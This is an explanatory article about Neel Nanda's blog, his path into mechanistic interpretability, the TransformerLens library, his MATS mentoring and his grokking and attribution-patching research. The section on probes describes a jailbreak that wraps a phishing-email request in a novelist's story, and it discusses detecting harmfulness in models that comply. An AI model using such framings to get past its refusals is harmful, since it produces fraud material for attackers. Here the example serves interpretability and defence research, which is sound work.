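# Neel Nanda's blog and its role in mechanistic interpretability

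## The site, its author and the move to forums, 2020 to 2026

neelnanda.io is the personal website of Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what a trained neural network computes internally, by examining and intervening on its parts. The site has a general blog of about fifty numbered posts, most of them on habits, friendship and clear thinking, and a separate section of sixteen posts on interpretability. Nanda filled that second section between October 2022 and July 2023, largely with material for newcomers, and it became an entry point to the field. His newer technical writing appears mainly on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites.

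### Rough drafts, 2020 to 2022

Nanda started the blog in June 2020, the year he graduated in mathematics from Cambridge, and for two years he wrote about subjects other than interpretability. In *About Me*, he describes the blog as an exercise in being less of a perfectionist. He wrote each post as a first draft with little editing, and he warns readers that he cut many of the caveats a proper treatment would need.

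In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Nanda recalled challenging himself to write a post a day for a month. The numbering of the posts is consistent with this, as he had reached post 26 by 5 July 2020. Early titles include *Stop Pressing the Try Harder Button*, *Taking Social Initiative* and *Emotions Are Bayesian Evidence*. He had written forty posts by the end of the year. He wrote nine more over the next eighteen months, some of them on effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and on the risk that AI poses to humanity.

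Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, wrote in his summary that the daily posts "helped seed the field of mechanistic interpretability". That cannot be right as it stands, because that month's posts were about self-improvement. Nanda published his first interpretability post in August 2022. It analysed grokking, the sudden improvement that some small networks show long after they have memorised their training data. In the interview, Nanda made the looser and more plausible claim that the challenge got him past his reluctance to publish, which helped him produce the later material.

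### From Cambridge to DeepMind

Nanda had interned at two trading firms and nearly went into finance. Instead he spent the year after Cambridge on three AI safety internships, at the Future of Humanity Institute, DeepMind and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. He said in a 2023 podcast interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, that nothing he did there really clicked. Then Chris Olah, whose studies of image-recognition networks had opened up the field, offered him a job at the AI company Anthropic. There Nanda helped write *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a paper on how to reverse-engineer transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

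After Anthropic he worked independently, and most of the interpretability section dates from this period. In an episode released in February 2023, the host of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk research, introduced him as an independent researcher who was also producing resources to build up the field and was about to join DeepMind. Later that year, Nanda told The Inside View that the field had only 30 to 50 people. He expected to be an ordinary researcher at DeepMind, but the team's lead stepped down a few months after Nanda arrived, and he took over.

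### What the technical posts study

On AXRP, Nanda compared the work to reverse-engineering a compiled program. A compiler turns readable code into a binary file that people mostly can't read, but a patient engineer can work back to something like the original. Nobody wrote source code for a neural network, though. Training adjusted its numbers until it did its task well, so there may be no readable original to recover. Nanda (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, described the field's core hypothesis as a bet that networks learn algorithms people can understand, even though training doesn't reward them for being legible.

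A jailbreak is wording meant to get around a model's refusals. For example, a chatbot might refuse to write a phishing email, but comply when the user puts the request in a story about a novelist who needs a realistic email for the plot.

The model passes either prompt through a stack of layers, each of which does simple arithmetic using parameters, the numbers that training has fixed. An *activation* is the set of numbers the model produces at some internal point while processing an input. Activations differ from prompt to prompt. Anyone with a copy of the model can read all of them, but it is hard to know what they mean.

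A *linear probe* is a linear classifier trained on activations to test whether they carry particular information. For the phishing case, a researcher would collect activations from many prompts and label each prompt harmful or harmless. Training adjusts a list of weights **w** and a constant b so that **w** · **a** + b is positive for harmful prompts and negative for harmless ones, where **a** is the list of activations at one layer. Nanda described an experiment of this kind in the first part of his interview with 80,000 Hours. Models that complied with a jailbreak still carried the information that the request was harmful, and a probe could detect it. He added that nobody had yet had much opportunity to design jailbreaks against such a probe, so its performance under attack was still unknown.

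A probe can find information that the model never uses. *Activation patching* tests whether the model uses it by copying an activation from one run into another and measuring how much the output changes. The researcher runs the model on the plain phishing request, saves the activation at one layer, and inserts it at the same point while the model processes the novelist version. If the model now refuses, the refusal depends on something in that activation. If nothing changes, the researcher tries another layer.

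Unlike both of these methods, a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) does not require the researcher to start with a specific question. It is a small network trained to approximate activations as combinations of a few items from a large learned dictionary, and researchers hope that each item is interpretable. The approximation is **a** ≈ f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + …, where each **d** is a dictionary item and nearly all of the f's are zero for any one prompt. On the novelist prompt, the items with non-zero f's might include one that tracks fraud and another that tracks fiction.

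SAEs appeal to researchers because many neurons, the individual units of a network, seemed to respond to unrelated things. A famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that networks pack many concepts into too few neurons, so researchers have to separate the concepts first. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire now rejects that explanation, arguing in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its standard examples and that people can study most neurons directly.

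### The interpretability section and the videos

Nanda opened the section on 14 October 2022 and added ten posts in under eleven weeks. It eventually grew to sixteen. Seven are walkthroughs or recordings, and five are guides, including a list of prerequisites and a long glossary. One compares interpretability with reverse-engineering software. Only three present his own research: a post on attribution patching (a fast, gradient-based approximation to activation patching), one on a network trained to play the board game Othello, and one on how models keep track of word positions.

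Thirteen of the section's sixteen entries had appeared by 4 February 2023, about when Nanda joined DeepMind. The last came out on 18 July 2023, and nothing newer had been added as of October 2026. Judging by the timing, the new job was probably one reason for the slowdown. The general blog had no new posts between post 49 in June 2022 and post 50 in March 2025. Post 51, on Socratic persuasion, followed that May, and in August Nanda was inviting applications to MATS, an AI safety research training programme that pairs participants with mentors.

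The section's first post was also the start of his YouTube work on interpretability. Nanda told The Inside View that he took the idea from Cammarata, who had recorded himself reading an interactive paper and commenting on it. Nanda thought *A Mathematical Framework* was a very good paper that most people did not understand. One evening he talked through it until three in the morning in a call booth at a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area, using a laptop microphone and drawing diagrams on the trackpad. The unedited recording ran for three hours.

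The video had about 5,000 views when he gave that interview in 2023. When he recorded the conversation with 80,000 Hours on 21 July 2025, he put the figure at around 30,000, which is a lot of views for three hours of commentary on a technical paper. Nanda also said that several viewers had found the paper baffling until they watched him explain it.

Later walkthroughs were often conversations, partly because Nanda found it easier to turn up for an appointment than to start a monologue. In one from November 2022, he went through a paper with three of its authors, Kevin Wang, Arthur Conmy and Alexandre Variengien. Conmy later co-wrote work with him at DeepMind.

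Other videos show research as it happens. In the first one on the site, also from November 2022, Nanda investigates whether a transformer can derive the positions of words without being given them. By the time of the Inside View interview, he had published seven hours of these recordings and had another sixteen hours unreleased. When the host asked how he got from looking at a model's numbers to a theory of what it was doing, Nanda referred people to these videos. He also recorded them because announcing that he would do research on an open video call for several hours made him get it done.

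### LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

LessWrong is a public discussion site that grew out of an interest in clear reasoning and has long hosted arguments about the dangers of AI. Users' votes give each post a score and each author a running total called karma. The Alignment Forum is its moderated section for research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. It has its own web address and a smaller, approved membership, and its posts also appear on LessWrong.

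This crossposting gives a text two audiences and two scores. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda and Smith (2025) wrote with six colleagues and posted on 1 December, has scored 151 on LessWrong and 62 on the Alignment Forum. Votes from established users count for more, so neither score is a count of readers.

Nanda wrote or co-wrote twenty LessWrong posts between 16 June and 3 December 2025, more than the interpretability section of his own site received in nine months. He was the sole author of only two, a call for MATS applicants and a long guide to becoming an interpretability researcher, which he posted on 2 September. On 3 September he made the last edit to the equivalent guide on neelnanda.io, whose address now ends in "old". His LessWrong karma was 13,175 that December.

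The other eighteen posts had co-authors, often colleagues at DeepMind or junior researchers Nanda was supervising through MATS. Some were early versions of formal papers. ML Anthology, an index of machine learning publications, lists three papers from ICLR 2026, one of the field's main conferences, that correspond to LessWrong posts from July, September and October 2025. All three list Nanda last, where machine learning papers usually put the senior supervisor. The older site carried Nanda's own explanations and experiments, whereas a LessWrong post with his name on it is more likely to report work that he guided and other people carried out.

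Nanda still thinks of posting on LessWrong as blogging. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the day after the December post went up, he told the audience about "a pair of blog posts" he had put out there at four in the morning.

The forum posts continued through 2026, and several from that year build on work at Anthropic. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models*, published on 6 July 2026, described a set of patterns inside the company's Claude models. Each pattern corresponds to a word and can be active while the model is writing something else. The researchers named the set the J-space after the Jacobian, a table of derivatives showing how much each output of a function changes with each input.

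By late October, one of Nanda's recent LessWrong posts had applied the associated reading tool, the J-lens, to Qwen3.6-27B, a Chinese open-weight model. When the model was given ambiguous text, the Chinese phrase for "what does this mean" became active in its J-space. Shifting the model's activations away from the phrase changed how it answered. A second post proposed the R-lens, a variant of the J-lens that gives clearer readings in the earlier layers. A third introduced WorkspaceBench, a set of 3,356 questions for testing how well tools that translate activations into text recover a model's intermediate steps.

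## Guides, software and mentoring for newcomers

Reading or patching a model's activations requires software that can access them while the model runs. Anthropic had an internal tool for this, Garcon, built by Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah, but Nanda could no longer use it after he left. Plenty of free software could train or run a model, but very little helped people work out what was going on inside one. In 2022 he wrote TransformerLens, an open-source Python library for reading and changing the activations of language models, to fill this gap. In its documentation, he recalls being "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling". He credits much of the library's design to Garcon.

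Someone new to the field could learn the library, follow one of Nanda's guides, and then apply to do a project under his supervision.

### Loading, caching and hooks

A user first loads a model by name. One command then runs a prompt through it and returns the output and a *cache*, a stored copy of the activations at each internal point. To change an activation, the user writes a *hook*, a function that attaches to a chosen point in the model. When the computation reaches that point, the library passes the activation to the function, and the model continues with whatever the function returns.

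Activation patching requires only a cache and a hook. The cache holds the activation from the first run, and the hook puts it into the second. Trying every layer takes a few more lines of code.

The library also uses the same names for corresponding parts of different models. Developers name these parts inconsistently, so code that works on one model often fails on another. For example, OpenAI's GPT-2 keeps its layers under `transformer.h`, while Meta's Llama keeps them under `model.layers` (Dumas, 2025, *nnterp*).

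Nanda told newcomers that they didn't need much computing power. He wrote that many important problems could be solved with a small model in Colab, Google's browser-based coding service.

### Maintenance and use

People other than Nanda have maintained the library for most of its life. PyPI's *TransformerLens* page for an early release lists Joseph Bloom as the maintainer. Nanda also mentored Bloom through MATS. Bloom then asked Bryce Meyer, a software engineer, to take over. Meyer writes in *TransformerLens 2.0* that he started in April 2024 and within a month had merged about 30 contributions, many of which had waited a long time for a reply. Jonah Larson succeeded Meyer as primary maintainer in February 2026.

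Nanda still helped with funding. In 2025 he wrote on the *TransformerLens Bridge Funding* page of Manifund, a site where people back charitable projects, that he had suggested Meyer apply and had paid for two months of the work. He added that he had not been involved in the library for a while.

That money went towards fixing the library's main weakness. Nanda's original design rebuilt each type of model inside one common implementation, so that interpretability code written once would work on all of them. But somebody had to rebuild each new type of model that came out, and any mistake could make the copy behave differently from the original. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, says support for new models fell behind what researchers wanted to study.

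Version 3.0, released on 17 April 2026, wraps the model code published on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, without changing it, and adds the familiar hooks and caches. Larson reported support for 48 architectures and 9,000 models at launch, compared with about two dozen model families when version 2.0 came out. Old code still runs through a compatibility layer, but its results can differ slightly unless the user turns on a setting, because earlier versions adjusted a model's parameters on loading and version 3.0 doesn't.

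Many people outside Nanda's circle use the library. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field's methods and software, calls it a key practical tool. A commenter on the Manifund page counted over 500 public code repositories that relied on it, including some from Meta and from the safety organisations Redwood Research and Apollo Research. Nanda is an author on five of the eight research works in the documentation's gallery, but most of those date from 2023.

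depscope's *transformer-lens* page, from a third-party package tracker, showed about 19,350 downloads a week in spring 2026, when the version was 3.1.0. That does not mean 19,350 people. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* describes such counts as highly inaccurate, partly because the standard installer reuses saved copies, which lowers them. Automated tests push the other way, since they can reinstall a package every time somebody edits a project.

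### Tools for larger models

TransformerLens suits models that fit on one machine. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) presents an alternative for larger models. The NNsight library records an experiment as a set of instructions. NDIF, a shared computing service, runs them on a model it has already loaded and sends back the results. A student with a laptop can therefore, in principle, patch activations in the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

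For smaller models, speed is little reason to choose one library over the other. TransformerLens took about 21 seconds to load an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and NNsight took about 6, but both then ran the same activation patching experiment in a third of a second. Running the experiment remotely on NDIF began to save time at around 3 billion parameters.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also checked which models 184 interpretability papers studied. Of the papers published since February 2023, 61% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores 25%. Better open models were available by then. The researchers suggest that engineering barriers were part of the reason, but small models are also quicker to experiment on, and Nanda was recommending them to beginners.

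NNsight keeps Hugging Face's inconsistent names, so Dumas, a MATS researcher, wrote nnterp to add a common set of names on top of it. His November 2025 paper describes a trade-off between TransformerLens's consistent names and NNsight's exact copies of the original models. TransformerLens 3.0 has since removed much of that trade-off by wrapping the original models too. At launch, however, its new loading system did not support the old option for splitting a model across several chips, so NNsight was still the better choice for very large models.

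### The two beginners' guides

Nanda's first guide for newcomers, *Concrete Steps to Get Started*, came out in December 2022. It covered the basics of transformers and the new TransformerLens library, and a companion list offered 200 open problems to try. The TransformerLens documentation still includes the pitch from that period that the field is young and small, plenty of easy work is left, and ideas usually go untried because there aren't enough people.

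In the September 2025 replacement, Nanda is more cautious about sending beginners straight to open problems. He tells them to spend at most a month, or about 200 working hours, on the basics. In that time they should build a small transformer from scratch and learn to code four techniques: activation patching, linear probes, using (but not training) an SAE, and finding the texts that most strongly activate part of a model. He warns people with academic habits against spending months reading papers before writing any code.

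Nanda then recommends two to four weeks of throwaway projects, each lasting one to five days. These don't need to be original or shown to anyone. He reasons that people learn fastest where they get feedback fastest. A beginner finds out within minutes whether an experiment runs, but might need months to find out whether a research question was worth asking. He suggests making a new plot every few minutes where possible, changing approach after two hours of learning nothing, and spending at least an hour at the end of each project reviewing what went wrong.

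After that, the reader moves on to sprints of one or two weeks. At the end of each sprint, they decide whether to continue, and Nanda recommends dropping the project unless it looks really promising. This is meant to stop people from spending months on their first ambitious idea. People who follow the advice will also abandon some projects that needed another two weeks, which Nanda accepts in exchange for more attempts.

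The 2025 guide also has much more on using language models as tutors and coding assistants, and on finding a mentor. By then Nanda had changed his mind about which problems were worth working on, and he warns readers about research fads.

### The happiness exercise

In one exercise in the 2025 guide, the reader builds a *steering vector*, a direction added to a model's activations to shift its behaviour. The suggested model is GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that runs on an ordinary laptop. It has twelve layers and passes 768 numbers per token (a word or piece of a word) from one layer to the next. Each layer reads these numbers, which researchers call the residual stream, and adds to them.

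The reader first asks a stronger language model to write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones. They run all 64 through GPT-2 Small and save the activations at the middle layer. Then they average the happy activations, average the sad ones, and subtract:

**v** = mean(happy) − mean(sad)

If each activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) for happy prompts and (1, 2) for sad ones, the steering vector would be (4, 0). The subtraction cancels the second number, which might reflect something both sets of prompts share, such as being in English.

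To steer the model, the reader attaches a hook at the same layer to replace each activation **a** with **a** + c**v**, where c is a number they choose. With c = 0.5, an activation of (2, 3) would become (4, 3). GPT-2 Small then continues new prompts, and another language model rates how happy the text sounds. If the vector works, the ratings go up.

Nanda also advises leaving out each prompt's first token when averaging, because its activations are often unusually large and would distort the result. He suggests trying many values of c, since a small one may do nothing and a very large one can turn the output into nonsense.

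Even if the rating rose, the vector might be pushing the model towards holidays rather than happiness if most of the happy prompts were about holidays and most of the sad ones about funerals. Reading the outputs and testing the vector on prompts about other subjects would help to check this. Nanda wants beginners to practise this kind of doubt, and he warns that feeling convinced of a result is very different from the result being true.

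### The MATS stream

Nanda uses three rounds to choose the people he supervises through the MATS training programme. His August 2025 call began with a research task, in which applicants spent about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice. They could take two more hours to write a summary. He encouraged them to use language models and said the best applications would teach him something new.

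About 32 people then joined a paid five-week online phase. They spent the first three weeks preparing part-time with small projects, reading and talks, and the last two working full-time on a project in pairs. Nanda used these projects to pick about eight people for a 12-week research phase in Berkeley, where they again worked in pairs. Each pair wrote a paper and met with him for 90 minutes every week.

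The long first task was meant to let people without strong credentials compete, and it seems to have helped at least some of them get in. Five of the eight researchers in the cohort before that call had little previous interpretability experience. Over four cohorts, Nanda listed nine PhD students or recent graduates, seven undergraduates, five former software engineers, two quantitative traders and a former entrepreneur, among others. But an unpaid task of 12 hours or more and a two-week full-time sprint also favour people with time to spare.

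Nanda repeated the format for summer 2026. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) gave a deadline of 23 December 2025 and again gave plans for about 32 people online and about eight in person. The stream appears to be continuing into the winter 2027 cohort. According to MATS's *Arthur Conmy* page, Conmy, a former scholar of Nanda's who now runs his own stream, will interview people from Nanda's research sprint whom Nanda doesn't take.

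In the August 2025 call, Nanda said he had mentored 50 junior researchers in three years and supervised more than 30 MATS papers, 15 of them at top conferences. Seven alumni were doing interpretability research at frontier AI companies, and two led research teams at the UK government's AI Security Institute. By September 2026, MATS's *Neel Nanda* page gave the number of scholars as about 60, though his biography further down the page still had about 50 alumni.

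Outside sources back up parts of this. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* page lists Bloom, the former TransformerLens maintainer, as head of Model Transparency at the Institute. Conmy led a team under Nanda at Google DeepMind in 2025 and has since moved to Anthropic. ML Anthology lists a 2025 conference paper on how models recognise whether they know about a person or thing, which matches one of the scholars' projects in Nanda's call. ML Anthology doesn't mark which papers came out of MATS, so it can't be used to confirm the total of 15.

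### How much of the field came this way

In 2023, Nanda told The Inside View that only 30 to 50 people worked in the field, about as many as he has mentored. 80,000 Hours now puts the number in the hundreds.

Converting that to a share of today's field is harder. If "hundreds" means 300, 50 people would be 17% of the field, and if it means 900, under 6%. Both figures assume that everyone he mentored stayed in interpretability, because the 50 passed through over three years while the "hundreds" are people working in the field at one time. The *Other interpretability* page of Shallow Review, a catalogue of AI safety research, estimates 30 to 60 full-time equivalents, but this isn't a total for the field because the page covers only work that fits none of the catalogue's other interpretability categories.

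The comparison with all of MATS is a little firmer, because both figures count people from the same kind of programme. When MATS advertised its summer 2026 cohort, it counted 446 fellows over four years, and Nanda's 50 would be 11% of them. In August 2026, MATS reported 631 alumni, and Nanda's 60 would be just under 10% of them. MATS also trains people in subjects such as policy and biosecurity, so Nanda's share of its interpretability researchers must be higher, though MATS doesn't say how many of those there are. His share of new places may be falling. MATS announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors on its *Summer 2026* page, and Nanda's planned eight fellows would be about 7% of that cohort.

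These percentages leave out anyone who read a guide, watched a video or used the library without working with Nanda. That group is probably much larger, but his influence on it is also the hardest to separate from other people's. ARENA, a training course for AI safety engineers, is an example. Callum McDougall, who wrote its interpretability tutorials, said on the Manifund page that TransformerLens had been invaluable in creating the course. The tutorials use the library, and Nanda recorded videos to go with the one on building GPT-2. In his guide, Nanda directs beginners to ARENA. Another tutorial covers induction heads, a mechanism for repeating earlier patterns in a text. Nanda and his colleagues described this mechanism when he worked at Anthropic.

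Nanda, ARENA, Anthropic and MATS could each fairly claim to have helped a student who took that course, read Anthropic's papers and then got a place at MATS, so adding up their totals would count that student four times. The figures above therefore don't show what share of the field came in because of Nanda. A survey could investigate this by asking researchers what they came across first and what they would have done without it.

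The career results of his scholars are similarly hard to credit to his mentoring, because he selects people for their research ability. Someone who does well in a 12-hour task and then beats three-quarters of a strong group in a two-week sprint had a good chance of publishing anyway. Conmy and another scholar, Josh Engels, already had several interpretability papers when they joined, although Nanda reports that both said he still helped a fair amount.

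The people who narrowly missed out would make a better comparison. Nanda reports that in the cohort before his August 2025 call, five people who went no further than the online phase found other MATS mentors as a result of taking part, and that he helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprint projects. Many of those he turned down were evidently able to do publishable research. But they had also had five weeks of the programme and some of his help, so their outcomes don't show what would have happened without him either.

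Later cohorts also had better tools. In the 2025 guide, Nanda wrote that his scholars of six months earlier had been strikingly better than those of a year earlier, and he attributed a good part of the improvement to better language models.

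## Technical claims of 2022 and 2023 and how they fared

Nanda also published his own research while he built these resources for newcomers. Three of his posts from August 2022 to March 2023 made claims precise enough for others to test. He has written that people often know him for the first, on grokking.

### How a small network learned to add

Nanda posted *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* on the Alignment Forum in August 2022. He had trained a one-layer transformer to add pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 whenever the total reaches 113 or more. The network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of those right but still failed on the others. Then, after roughly 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100%.

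His collaborator Tom Lieberum had noticed that the numbers inside such a network rose and fell in regular waves. Nanda worked out that this happened because the network had learned to turn addition into rotation.

A clock face shows how this works. The numbers 0 to 11 are spaced around a circle at 30° intervals, so 10 is at 300° and 5 is at 150°. The two angles add up to 450°, which is a full turn plus 90°. The number at 90° is 3, which is also what 10 + 5 equals on a clock.

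The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

The number 10 has a cosine of about 0.5 and a sine of about −0.87, and the number 5 has a cosine of about −0.87 and a sine of about 0.5. Putting these into the identities gives a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1, which is the point at 90°. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the result. The answer 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

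With 113 numbers on the circle, the neighbours would score 0.998, almost as much as the right answer. So Nanda's network does the same sum on five circles, each with a different spacing between consecutive numbers, and adds up the scores. On the clock, a second circle might put consecutive numbers 150° apart. The answer 3 would then total 2, and no other answer would total more than 1.

*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) expanded the post into a conference paper and tested the explanation by deleting parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies, the paper's term for the spacings, made the network much worse. Removing everything except the five cut its loss, the measure of error used in training, by 70%. If the network had also relied on another method, the second deletion should have raised the loss.

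Knowing the finished algorithm let the researchers follow its development through training. At each stage, they measured the network's performance with only the five frequencies and without them. The network had memorised the training pairs by about pass 1,400. Over the next 8,000 passes it gradually built the rotation method, but its error on unseen pairs barely changed. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumped only when weight decay, a setting that keeps shrinking a network's parameters, removed what was left of the memorised answers.

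### The conjecture about sudden changes

In the post, Nanda also made the much broader conjecture that sudden jumps are a normal part of learning. He reasoned that the parts of a circuit (a group of components that together carry out one computation) are of little use until they all work, so training strengthens each part slowly at first and faster as the others improve. He suggested that a large model learns so many circuits at different times that the jumps would add up to a smooth curve.

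Nanda had some evidence from other small tasks. With plenty of data, his networks improved suddenly, and when he restricted the data and added weight decay, they grokked. One learned five-digit addition from 700 examples. A commenter argued that the sudden improvements were an artefact of AdamW, the optimiser Nanda had used, but withdrew the argument in January 2023 after finding a mistake in it.

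Nanda labelled the extension to large models as speculative, and later work has mostly concentrated on the small tasks. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that they could not predict when a jump would happen. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still describes grokking as the setting where researchers have most completely demonstrated this way of tracking hidden progress. The survey also credits Varma and colleagues with an explanation based on competition between the memorised and general solutions. From this they correctly predicted that a network could go back from generalising to memorising.

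### Clocks and pizzas

The analysis left open whether other networks would learn to add in the same way. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained a similar transformer but fixed its attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, at a constant value. This version seemed to find the midpoint between the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles.

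On a clock face, the midpoints of all pairs of numbers that add up to 3 lie on one straight line through the centre. These pairs include 1 and 2, and also 10 and 5, because 15 is 3 on a clock. The midpoints of these two pairs are on opposite sides of the centre. The researchers called this the Pizza algorithm, because the lines for different sums divide the circle into slices, and they called Nanda's version the Clock.

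The Pizza method has trouble with numbers that are opposite each other on the clock face, because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, even though the sums are 8 and 10. A network using this method should therefore give weaker scores when the two numbers are nearly opposite, and Zhong and colleagues found that pattern. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the modified network's outputs, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. Networks also switched sharply between the two methods as the researchers varied network width and attention strength.

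If two very similar networks could learn different ways to add, large language models might have few circuits in common. That would make it harder to study one network and apply the results to others.

Two papers from 2025 disputed the finding. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued that both methods are versions of one procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5 is 8. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and several frequencies together pick out one.

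In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues then examined trained networks that Zhong's team had published. They found the midpoint pattern in the supposed Clock network too, and in hundreds of networks they trained themselves. They concluded that the Clock does not arise naturally in practice.

If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, Nanda was correct about the circles and the frequencies but wrong about an intermediate step. The disagreement may be smaller than it sounds, because they studied the numbers going into the neurons, whereas Nanda had fitted formulas to the numbers coming out. They found that the numbers going in were a sum of two cosines, one for each of the model's inputs. The neurons set negative values to zero, and Nanda had noticed in 2022 that this turns a sum of two cosines partly into their product, which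 the trigonometric identities need.

### What later work added

The broad picture has held up in 2026. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 31 with a range of training methods, and every method that led to grokking produced the same wave-based algorithm. The number of neurons it used varied widely, from about 154 out of 256 with a standard method to 254 when the researchers evened out the training signal across neurons. The smaller circuits adapted to subtraction about twice as fast, while the larger ones were more robust to losing neurons.

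*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explained how individually unreliable neurons can together give the right answer. Their errors point in different directions and cancel out, much as in a majority vote. The paper also proved, for a simplified network, that each neuron's random starting values determine which frequency it ends up with. Nanda had guessed in 2022 that such circuits form mostly because of lucky starting values.

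The algorithm's structure may also appear earlier than he thought. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026), networks trained on many wrong labels got only 0.4% of answers right, but idealised copies built from the wave patterns in their weights got 95.8%. Building those copies required knowing the right algorithm, so the original networks could not add by themselves, though they contained much of the structure they would have needed. Why training produces these waves is less settled, and *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that earlier studies had not fully explained it.

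In a review under his post, Nanda called the grokking work one of the coolest pieces of research he had done, but thought people were too interested in the algorithm and in grokking itself. He valued the work mainly as proof that researchers could reverse-engineer something unexpected from a trained network. In a later list of recommended papers, he wrote that nothing important in the field had properly built on it. Most follow-ups study the same toy task, which is largely consistent with his view.

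In that list, Nanda also described the paper as the most rigorous reverse-engineering work available, and perhaps the only truly rigorous example. A commenter replied that *The Clock and the Pizza* seemed comparably rigorous, and pointed to newer work, including their own, which used explanations of a model to prove how well it performs. Nanda accepted the criticism and changed his description to "one of the most". He had not read the other papers closely enough to recommend them, so he linked to the comment instead.

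### Attribution patching

Activation patching requires a new run of the model for every activation a researcher wants to test. In February 2023 Nanda published a shortcut in *Attribution Patching*, based on an unfinished project from his time at Anthropic. He gave much of the credit to his former colleagues there.

His test case used GPT-2 Small and pairs of similar sentences. In the first sentence of one pair, John and Mary go to a store and John gives the bag to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". In the second, Mary gives the bag, so the next word should be "John". The output measure, m, is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Activation patching measures how much m rises when an activation's value from the first sentence, **a**₁, replaces its value from the second, **a**₀.

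Attribution patching estimates this rise from the gradient, which gives the rate at which m changes as each number in the activation changes. For a small change, the effect is roughly the size of the change multiplied by the rate:

m(**a**₁) − m(**a**₀) ≈ (**a**₁ − **a**₀) · ∇m(**a**₀)

Suppose **a**₀ is (1, 2), **a**₁ is (3, 1) and the gradient is (0.5, −0.2). The first number rises by 2, which adds 1 to m. The second falls by 1, which adds another 0.2. Patching this activation should therefore raise m by about 1.2.

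One backward pass, a calculation that works back from the output, gives the gradients for every activation at once. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads. Testing them individually takes 144 forward passes, plus one to save the activations from the first sentence. Attribution patching covers all of them with two forward passes and one backward pass. A backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so attribution patching needs about 36 times less computation. The reduction is greater for finer tests. Nanda estimated that testing every head at every position in a 100-token prompt on the larger GPT-2 XL would take 30,000 times less computation with attribution patching.

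The estimate is less reliable for large changes. Nanda found that it worked well for individual heads but badly for the whole residual stream. It can also fail when the gradient is close to zero. The attention a head gives to one word follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends. If patching moved the head's internal score for that word from −10 to 10, its attention would rise from almost 0 to almost 1. But the curve is so flat at −10 that the estimated change would be only 0.0009. An important head could therefore look irrelevant.

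The Google DeepMind paper AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), which Nanda co-wrote, identified this as one of two main reasons for missing important components. The fix was to recalculate the attention exactly. The other reason was cancellation. A component might raise m directly but lower it through later layers, and if the two effects almost balance, a small error in the estimate can hide both. To stop the effects from cancelling, the improved method, also called AtP*, repeats the backward calculation, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time.

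In tests by Kramár and colleagues, the original attribution patching method beat the other fast alternatives to activation patching, and AtP* did better still. They also showed how to set an upper limit on the probability that AtP* had missed something important.

Other researchers used the estimate to find whole circuits. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy applied it to the connections between components and removed the least important connections. They reported that this outperformed all existing automated methods.

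Attribution patching has therefore worked well for the purpose Nanda proposed, finding promising components for researchers to check with slower methods. But Nanda co-wrote one of these two evaluations, and his former scholar Conmy co-wrote the other.

### The Othello board

In Othello, players take turns placing pieces on a board, and each move flips any of the opponent's pieces that it traps in a line. Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or showing it the board. They then trained probes to test whether it tracked the pieces anyway.

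The error rate was 20.4% for linear probes and 1.7% for nonlinear probes, which were small networks. The team concluded that the transformer represented the board nonlinearly. This worried Nanda, because much of his approach relied on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models store features as directions in their activations. Linear probes and steering vectors both depend on such directions.

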